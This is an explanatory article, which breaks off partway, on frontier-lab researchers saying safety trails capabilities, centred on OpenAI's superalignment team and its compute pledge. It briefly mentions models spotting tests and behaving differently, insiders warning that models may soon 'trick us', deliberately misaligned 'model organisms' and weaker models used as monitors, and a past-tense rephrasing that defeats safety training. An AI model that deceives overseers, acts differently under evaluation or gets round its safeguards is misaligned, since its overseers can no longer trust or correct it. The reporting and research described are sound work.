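# Admissions by AI company researchers that safety work lags capabilities

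## What do insiders mean when they say safety lags capabilities?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers and leaders at frontier labs have said publicly that work to make their systems safe is falling behind work to make them powerful. Some said so as they resigned and others while still in their jobs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July 2026, urging the US government to back an international framework able to slow AI development.

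In AI research, capabilities are whatever a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. Safety is a looser term that covers keeping people from misusing a model, keeping the model itself from doing harm, and finding out what dangers a new model brings before the public can use it. So the complaint that safety lags capabilities can mean several things, and people who make it often mean more than one at once.

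### Inside a frontier lab

A lab makes a model by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers until the model does well at an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. The lab then refines the model with further training. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also note that the labs have models for internal use that are more capable than any available to the public.

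Some of a lab's safety staff do alignment research, which is work on getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The problem starts with the training objective, which captures only part of what the developers want. Some researchers deliberately produce badly behaved models in toy settings to see how easily the behaviour arises and which remedies work. They call these models "model organisms", the term biologists use for species such as the fruit fly that they study in the lab. Another approach is to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an overview of the field from early 2026, covers both approaches.

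Other staff test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and train it to refuse harmful requests. After release, they monitor how people use it and what it does. Much of this work now starts well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models in sealed-off computing environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour once the company's own staff use them, and guarding against misuse after public release.

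A safety framework is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt a model's development.

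Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

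Safety frameworks can fall behind too. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical. Companies also mostly police their own compliance with these frameworks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted in *Second key update* that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify.

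Safety staff at these companies, like their colleagues, receive part of their pay in shares. Employees own the shares only once they vest, and companies spread vesting over several years, commonly four in the American technology industry, to encourage people to stay. Somebody who leaves halfway through an even four-year schedule keeps half the shares and forfeits the rest. A safety researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast therefore also owns part of it and would own more by staying.

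### Four different complaints

Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried...*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that researchers thought the leading companies were too focused on racing towards more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. This view combines claims about rivalry between companies, managers' priorities and the state of safety work, and any of these claims could be true without the others.

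A researcher who says, "Nobody knows how to make the next model safe," is making a technical claim that no known method is good enough. The claim is about the state of the science, so if it is true at one company, it is probably true at all of them, unless one has made a secret breakthrough.

Outsiders can examine a technical claim, because much of the evidence is in published papers and in models that anyone can test. Bengio and colleagues reviewed that evidence and concluded that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. They describe how researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. They also describe a more worrying problem, which is that models have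 become more likely to tell a test from real use, making good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

The companies concede part of this. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match.

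Outside checking is limited because the most capable models are kept inside the companies. OpenAI has begun to loosen this limit. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site within the company.

Some informed people also dispute the technical claim. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that labs improve their models in small steps, so they can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that gradual progress helps but says the field has been working "on easy mode", since its models are not yet really superhuman. They disagree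 about whether methods that work on systems weaker than their overseers will keep working once the systems are stronger. The good behaviour of an ordinary chatbot is weak evidence on that question.

A researcher who says "My team can't get the computing time to run its experiments" is making a resource claim, that safety teams get too little computing power, staff or time. The best-known case is OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on aligning systems smarter than people from July 2023 until the company dissolved it in May 2024. Checking such a claim requires budgets, staff lists and chip allocations, which companies seldom publish.

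Even a headcount is hard to verify from outside. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former employee's estimate that about 16 people remained of the about 30 who had been working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI. The company's reply, as Goldman reported it, defended its record but gave no number. If the estimate is right, it still doesn't establish that 16 is too few, because that depends on how hard the problem is and how many people can usefully work on it. A claim about resources therefore combines a private fact with a judgement, and outsiders can argue about the judgement even when they have to take the fact on trust.

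Some claims are about priority, meaning that launches or commercial aims override safety decisions. An insider making such a claim might say, "We launched on Thursday, though the testers had asked for two more weeks." To check it, someone would need the test schedule and the messages in which one person overruled another. Outsiders usually see only indirect evidence. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had once finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The company explained that the delay had let its teams do the tests better. If so, it missed the deadline by taking more care, not by rushing. Without the company's account, outsiders could not have known that the deadline was missed or why.

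The last claim, the race claim, is that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. An insider might say, "If we stop for six months, our rivals won't." Companies have written versions of this into their own rules. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. In earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Digital Watch's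 *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

Outsiders can check only part of a claim about a race between AI labs. Release dates and clauses like these are public, but how rivals would respond if one lab really stopped is a guess, because that has hardly happened. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 text that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, but Axios observed that neither company was stopping.

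The four claims are independent. A lab could give its alignment team all the compute it asked for and still lack a method that works on a system smarter than the people overseeing it. Another lab might have sound methods and a generous budget but skip the last tests to launch a week early. A company with no competitors could underfund its safety team out of indifference. Race and priority are the most closely linked, since competition gives labs a reason to hurry a launch. Even then, a lab that did hurry may be using competition as an excuse.

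These problems also need different remedies. More money would address a shortage of staff, but it might not produce a method that doesn't exist yet. An international agreement to slow down would help with a race but do little about a manager who ignores test results.

Safety can improve every year and still fall further behind if capabilities improve faster. Bengio and colleagues judge that general-purpose AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable and secure. But Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired their work, called the gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" a critical challenge, in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Bengio is an academic outside the frontier labs, so making the general complaint doesn't require inside knowledge, but giving the particulars does.

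### Reports and forecasts

Insiders also give odds of disaster, which are forecasts rather than reports of what has happened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer. Nothing in a company's files could settle whether that figure is right, and a single outcome, good or bad, would not show that it had been wrong. A statement that the testers asked for two more weeks and didn't get them is a report, and someone could check it against a document or with a second witness.

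Different people's forecasts often concern different events. Amodei's number covers an unspecified very bad outcome. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, estimated the probability of human extinction caused by AI, and in January 2026 cut it from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% if governments coordinate and spend seriously on safety. An average of these figures would not be the probability of any particular event. Neither Dalrymple nor Greenblatt works at a frontier lab, and Dalrymple's revision shows how much an estimate can change without any lab treating its safety team better or worse.

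In practice, insiders mix the two kinds of statement. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) relays what at least 24 sources told Axios that November. They said that researchers cannot control the most advanced models, which is a technical claim about the present. Some added that executives are out of touch with the size of the risks, an opinion about managers that comes close to a priority claim. One researcher made a conditional forecast, saying that if companies keep making models much smarter, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

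The technical claim also contains a hidden forecast. "No method exists that would control a system smarter than us" describes the present state of research, while "No such method will exist by the time somebody builds one" predicts how fast both alignment research and capabilities will advance. People move from the first claim to the second without noticing, but a reader who accepts the first still needs a reason to accept the second.

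### Who is speaking

The speakers fall into three groups, which differ in their view of the facts and their reasons to talk or keep quiet.

People who are leaving, or have left, no longer depend on the company for a salary, though they may hold its shares and may have signed agreements about what they can say. Their knowledge dates from their last day at work or earlier and covers the part of the company they worked in. The former OpenAI employee who estimated the staff numbers for Goldman said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes among the company's leaders.

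Current employees have more recent knowledge than former ones, but they also have a manager, a salary and unvested shares to consider. Some speak under their own names, while others, including many of the sources for the November 2026 reports, speak only anonymously through journalists. Readers cannot judge how much an anonymous source could have seen without knowing whether that person works on, say, alignment or advertising.

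Executives see the most because they know the budget, the launch calendar and whatever the company has learned about its rivals. Official documents such as safety frameworks belong with their statements, since the leadership approves them. Executives are also the only speakers who can do much about a resource or priority claim. When a junior researcher says the company needs more people working on safety, it is a complaint and possibly a bid for next year's budget, but a chief executive who says so can reasonably be asked when the hiring will start.

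## Why did the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team leave?

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in the same week in May 2024. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever said he was confident in OpenAI and made no complaint. Outsiders can examine this case more closely than most because OpenAI had published a numerical promise about the team's work and several of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

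### The 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, an AI system far smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning such a system within four years.

Leike and Sutskever admitted that nobody yet had a way to align AI systems much smarter than people. Developers mostly aligned their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they rate highly. This requires raters who can tell good answers from bad ones, and Leike and Sutskever expected people to lose that ability once the systems were much smarter than the raters. OpenAI had therefore published this technical claim as its own position ten months before Leike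 resigned.

Their plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher and then run it on a vast scale. Training it would mean grading work that people find hard to judge, so other AI systems would help. The team would run automated searches of the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. All of this takes compute (computing power), which mostly means time on specialised chips. Because the plan relied on AI systems to do research, the team couldn't make up for a shortage of chips by working harder.

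OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways. In the summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence.

The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Chips it bought later didn't count, so the pledge would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. If capacity rose fivefold, the pledge would be 4% of the new total. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" in its paraphrase, so its readers could easily have thought the pledge covered a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

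Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team who said that nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

There is also some doubt about who was supposed to receive the compute. In the longer wording, OpenAI dedicated it to a problem, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and expected many other teams to contribute. Most people read this as promising the superalignment team the whole fifth, though a strict reading could mean the team had no claim to all of it. Leike seemed pleased at the time, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’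 AI* (2023).

### The board crisis of November 2023

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on the board that fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed over how quickly to commercialise products and how to limit harm to the public. Others guessed that Sutskever had seen a frightening technical advance.

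Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, rejected the second story in a May 2024 podcast interview. Fortune (2024) reported that she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright, and that she blamed this for his firing. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes one of her examples, that Altman repeatedly gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, which made it virtually impossible for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

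Toner's complaint was about oversight. If she is right, the directors couldn't tell whether the processes were good or bad, even though it was their job to find out. This gives some support to the priority claim, because a board without accurate information cannot stop commercial aims from overriding safety, but it isn't an example of that happening.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner also describes a loss of trust, but she and OpenAI disagree about whether Altman's reports on safety contributed to it.

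In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he thought they should dismiss Altman. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of the memo, as discussed in the deposition, concerned management, such as Altman telling two executives conflicting things about how the company would be run.

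The episode most related to safety concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether the company's lawyer thought the model needed to go before the board that reviewed releases for safety. When asked whether the model had gone through that review, Sutskever said he didn't know. He had heard the story from Murati and had not spoken to the lawyer. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

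One of the most senior people in AI safety relied on Murati's account of a safety review, without checking it, in a memo meant to remove Altman as chief executive. Murati may have been right, but the crisis is much better evidence that senior people distrusted Altman than that OpenAI skipped safety work.

Because of the firing, the superalignment team lost one of its leaders. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing and gave up his board seat. He officially kept his job, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work and had no further role in directing the team. Leike ran it without him from then on.

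### Leike's thread

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o. Leike resigned the same week and explained why in a thread on X on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes parts of the thread.

Jan Leike first wrote that leaving had been hard because people urgently needed to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI had already published the same technical claim in July 2023.

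Leike then wrote that he was leaving because he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. Altman could have denied that they disagreed, but he didn't. This is a claim about OpenAI's priorities, but a thin one. Leike didn't say what either side had proposed, so readers can't judge who was right.

He also said that much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and societal impact among the neglected subjects. This is a claim about both resources (how much effort these subjects got) and priorities (what got the effort instead). Because it covers much more than his own team's work, it is harder to dismiss as a manager's plea for his own budget. He also made a forecast, saying he was concerned that OpenAI was not on course to get these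 problems right.

Leike then wrote that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is milder than many later retellings, since he said "sometimes" and did not mention the 20% pledge. The compute claim is the only statement in the thread that a company record could directly confirm or refute.

In his most famous line about OpenAI's priorities, Jan Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had in recent years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He named no launch that had gone ahead against advice and no test that anyone had cut short, so the claim is a judgement. It deserves more weight than a junior engineer's would, because he was the company's head of alignment and one of its executives.

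Leike did not write that rivals had forced OpenAI's choices, and he ended by urging the remaining employees to change its culture, telling them "I am counting on you." That appeal makes sense only if he thought the company was free to choose differently. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A critic could say that the move gave him a motive to disparage OpenAI, but a researcher who meant what he had written and wanted to continue the same work would be just as likely to make it.

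### Sutskever's farewell

Three days earlier, Sutskever had written that OpenAI's trajectory was "nothing short of miraculous". He said he was confident that the company would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most of the work people do. He also endorsed Altman, Murati and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Fortune (2024) took the statement to suggest that he was leaving to pursue personal interests, not over safety.

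Sutskever's later testimony is consistent with that. When asked in the deposition why he left, he said he'd had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company. That company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with OpenAI.

Still, six months before publicly praising Altman, Sutskever had privately told the directors that Altman was a habitual liar. Perhaps he had changed his mind, or perhaps he saw no use in reopening a dispute he had lost. Departing OpenAI employees also faced exit contracts that discouraged criticism, though nothing in his testimony suggests that these shaped his post. His farewell omitted his earlier view of Altman, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's safety work was in good order. It is better evidence against the claim that both leaders left in protest, since Sutskever's own account, given twice and once under oath, is that he did not.

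### The end of the team

On the day of Leike's thread, OpenAI confirmed that the superalignment team no longer existed as a separate group. The company said it had begun integrating the work more deeply into its research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the reorganisation started before the resignations, and Leike may have resigned from a team that was already being absorbed into others. Kahn gives the opposite order, reporting that after both leaders had left, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts could be true if managers had begun moving the work before they told everyone that the team was finished.

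Gizmodo (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models. Some observers saw merit in the new arrangement. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes wrote that the researchers had been cloistered, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work beside the engineers building a model may well influence it more than a separate group would. But a separate group has its own budget, and outsiders can notice when the group disappears.

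### Did the compute arrive?

Four days after the thread, Kahn reported in Fortune that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and between reviews researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra chip time for new projects. According to these sources, the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

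Murati's role complicates any account of a safety faction opposing a commercial one. Sutskever testified that she supplied most of the screenshots for his memo against Altman, but Kahn's sources said she also helped turn down requests from Sutskever's team.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one of the sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

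Five of the sources said the trouble grew worse after the board crisis, which fits Leike's "past few months". They thought the team had lost the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. One source disagreed, saying the problem had been there from the start. If so, the failed attempt to remove Altman in November did not cause the shortage, though the claim that the team was short of compute would largely stand.

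Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20% was to be delivered. If the team was due 20% every year, then by the sources' account OpenAI clearly broke it. If the 20% was to build up evenly over four years, only a little over 4% was due by the time the team closed, so the team could have received "nothing close to 20%" and still been on schedule. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of it in the fourth year, nobody could have shown a breach by May 2024. But if OpenAI planned to catch up later, it had little reason to keep refusing the team's requests for extra chips, and closing the team removed the obvious recipient. The most natural reading of the July 2023 pledge was that the team would get a great deal of compute fairly soon, and according to the sources it didn't.

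That evidence has weak points. Kahn's six sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. They may have worked closely together, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than six independent accounts. A forum timeline, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, also quotes a TechCrunch report that the team's requests for computing power were often refused, but that report relied on someone from the team who could be one of Kahn's six. Every team in a frontier lab also wants more chips than it gets, and without figures for the other teams, outsiders can't tell whether superalignment fared worse. Unlike an ordinary disappointed department, though, superalignment had been publicly promised a specific share of OpenAI's computing power.

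### What Altman and Brockman replied

Altman replied the same day that he appreciated Leike's contributions and was sad to see him go. He agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He promised a longer post.

Altman and Brockman both signed that post, which came on 18 May. After thanking Leike, they said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities, called for international governance before that was popular, and helped to found the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks. They said it had also worked hard to release GPT-4 safely and had kept improving the model's behaviour and its monitoring for abuse. They wrote that the future would be harder, so OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and they pointed to the safety framework it had adopted in 2023.

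They expected people to rely increasingly on systems that use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. Making those systems safe, they said, would take an enormous amount of foundational work, including on how to supervise models at tasks people struggle to judge, which had been one of the superalignment team's main subjects. They weren't sure when such systems would meet the company's safety bar for release and accepted that this might delay launches. They called for tight feedback loops, rigorous testing, "world-class security, and harmony of safety and capabilities". They said OpenAI would keep doing safety research aimed at different timescales and keep working with governments. They concluded that there was no proven playbook and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

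The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, thought this longer response seemed to contain "exactly nothing new". That is a little harsh, since Kahn found a real position in it, that safety comes more from testing the models a company is building now than from theories about much stronger future ones. Somebody who holds that view could reasonably give a superalignment team less than it asks for. The remark about delaying launches also partly addresses the priority claim, although it only expresses willingness, and Leike had complained about past conduct.

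Leike had said that his team struggled for compute. In their reply, the two men didn't deny this, define the 20% or say how much compute the team received. They could have given the team's share as a percentage without telling competitors how many chips OpenAI owned. Their silence is weak evidence for Leike's claim, since companies avoid detailed arguments with former executives for many reasons, but it hurt their case because a favorable figure would have ended the argument.

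### Kokotajlo and Saunders

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. He told Vox, in a remark Kahn quotes, that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". In August he estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Goldman named eight who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, so outsiders can check part of the count.

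Kokotajlo thought the departures were "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than a walkout. He also complained, as Leike had not in his thread, that staff trying to publish research on the risks of AGI met a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. His own doubts predated the board crisis, which he said "sealed the deal".

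His count needs some care, because he had been gone for four months when he gave it and admitted that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. He also said that some of the superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Schulman, who was among the eight, wrote on leaving that August that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in it. He had led that research since May, and he too was going to Anthropic, so he had little to gain by flattering OpenAI. His account is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about resources, but he and Leike could both be right, since he was describing what leaders wanted to do in the summer and Leike was describing what his team had received by the spring.

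William Saunders, a researcher on the superalignment team, had left in February 2024. That August he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful models, arguing that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith". In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might be as little as three years away and that nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe and controllable. He said he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He accused the company of putting speed of deployment ahead of rigour. Unlike Leike, he also raised the race between companies, saying that the same incentives affected the whole industry.

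Saunders also testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This claim is specific enough that it could be checked against internal security records. It also makes Leike's complaint somewhat more concrete, since security was among the subjects he said were neglected.

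### The 2026 trial

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described much of the argument as being about whether Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

The former directors stood by their account. In video testimony, Toner described a pattern in Altman's behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Fortune (2026) reported. Another former director, Natasha McCauley, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sworn testimony carries more weight than a podcast interview, but both directors had already voted to fire him.

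Sutskever's evidence is harder to discount. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", such as building AGI safely. He also described the superalignment team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* put his stake in the company at about $7 billion, so he had a great deal to lose by harming it, even if he now runs a rival. His testimony doesn't change the reason he gave for leaving, but it makes his glowing farewell look even less like a full account of his views.

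He also helped OpenAI's defence by saying that building a computer as big as the human brain needed "a lot of dollars", and that the founders had agreed that becoming a for-profit company was the way to raise them. Altman made the same argument. It is the best reply to Leike's remark about shiny products, because commercial success helps to pay for the chips that safety researchers want, but it doesn't settle how many of those chips they should get.

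Testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former member of a different OpenAI safety team, supports Leike's claim about the company's priorities. She said she had watched OpenAI become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. According to The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony, the company also told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband the superalignment team. Every account from the time dates the disbanding to May of that year, so either Campbell or the reporter probably confused two team closures.

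Neither WIRED nor The Mendocino Voice reported any testimony about the 20% pledge or what the team received. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict concerned what OpenAI owed Musk and its charitable mission, not what it owed the superalignment team.

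## What did others who left OpenAI say?

Of the people who left OpenAI after Leike, Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell, Steven Adler and David Robinson wrote the parting statements that dealt most directly with safety. None of them repeated Leike's complaint that a safety team was short of computing power. Brundage and Adler wrote mostly about the whole industry, and Campbell criticised OpenAI only mildly. In October 2026, Robinson argued at length that OpenAI's basic way of working was unsafe.

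### Miles Brundage

Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He started as a research scientist on the policy team, later ran policy research, and finished as senior adviser for AGI readiness, leading a team that studied how the company and society should prepare for AGI. He also announced that OpenAI was breaking up that team.

Miles Brundage's best-known line is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he added that the world isn't ready either. By readiness he meant, roughly, being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. His claim therefore covers much more than the technical problem of alignment. A lab could be unready because it can't control its model, because it can't stop a foreign government from stealing it, or because nobody has settled who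 may use it and for what.

Brundage immediately added that he didn't think this statement would be controversial among OpenAI's leaders, and that whether the company and the world are on track to be ready in time is a separate question from whether they are ready now. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career, but he didn't say that OpenAI would fail to close them.

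If Brundage was right about the leaders, the line is more a description of what senior people at OpenAI already believed than a dissent. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, notes that Brundage listed Altman among those who had commented on drafts of the post. Altman didn't necessarily endorse the post, but he may well have had a chance to object to its description of the leadership's views.

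Brundage was more critical of AI companies in general, which he said don't necessarily give safety and security "the attention it deserves by default". One main reason he gave was that a company collects the profits from a launch while the public bears much of the risk, so its interests differ from society's. The other was that companies struggle to make believable promises about safety or to check one another's, so a careful company can't be sure its rivals are careful too. He thought companies therefore cut corners on everything from preventing biased or invented answers to investing in catastrophe prevention. He also opposed the idea that democracies should race autocracies to build AGI, partly because he expected such a race to encourage more corner-cutting.

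Brundage's claims about racing and priorities were about the industry, and he supported them with reasoning about incentives. He didn't name any company that had cut corners or any launch that had happened too early. Meyer's article includes a much more specific allegation, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. Brundage worked at OpenAI throughout that period but didn't write anything similar.

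Perhaps he knew of nothing bad enough to report. He also had a reason to hold back, because he wanted safety-minded people to keep working at OpenAI and a damning post would have discouraged them. In his farewell message he told colleagues that "we only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes", and that they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard. He probably didn't think they had everything under control, but he did not say that managers overrule safety staff.

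Brundage's stated reasons for leaving were mostly about independence. He accepted that a company may somewhat restrict what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's restrictions, but they had become too tight for him. He also thought people tend to dismiss warnings about AI from inside the industry as hype. Meyer suggests he may also have left because OpenAI had gradually narrowed his job as it hired senior policy staff, and had now given his economics researchers to its new chief economist. Brundage didn't mention this and didn't immediately answer Meyer's request for comment.

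An OpenAI spokesperson said that independent research would let Brundage have a wider effect and that the company was "excited to learn from his work". OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he hadn't decided whether to accept them because they might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Meyer reports nothing from the company on whether it was ready for AGI.

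Some of Brundage's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team too in February 2026, according to a timeline in Gizmodo. The company had now closed three groups concerned with the long-term effects of its technology in under two years. As with superalignment, the work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

### Rosie Campbell

Campbell, a policy researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2021, worked with Brundage on AGI readiness. At the end of November 2024 she published her farewell note to colleagues. With Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she thought she could do more for safe and beneficial AGI from outside. She wrote that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, and so had the departure of so many people who had shaped the company's culture.

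She reminded her colleagues that their mission was not simply to build AGI, and urged them not to assume that the current approach to safety would be good enough for the far more powerful systems that might arrive within the decade. This is a very cautious technical claim, since she didn't say the approach would fail. Her remark about culture leans towards a priority claim, but she didn't say which changes had troubled her or what they had led to, and she described no skipped tests or broken promises.

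In her testimony at the 2026 trial, she described OpenAI's turn towards products in sharper terms than any in the note. The press report of her testimony said that a team was closed in late 2024, and this was probably AGI readiness, her own team.

### Steven Adler

Adler left OpenAI in late 2024, after four years, and announced it on 27 January 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler's LinkedIn profile described him as an AI safety lead who had run safety research and programmes for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems.

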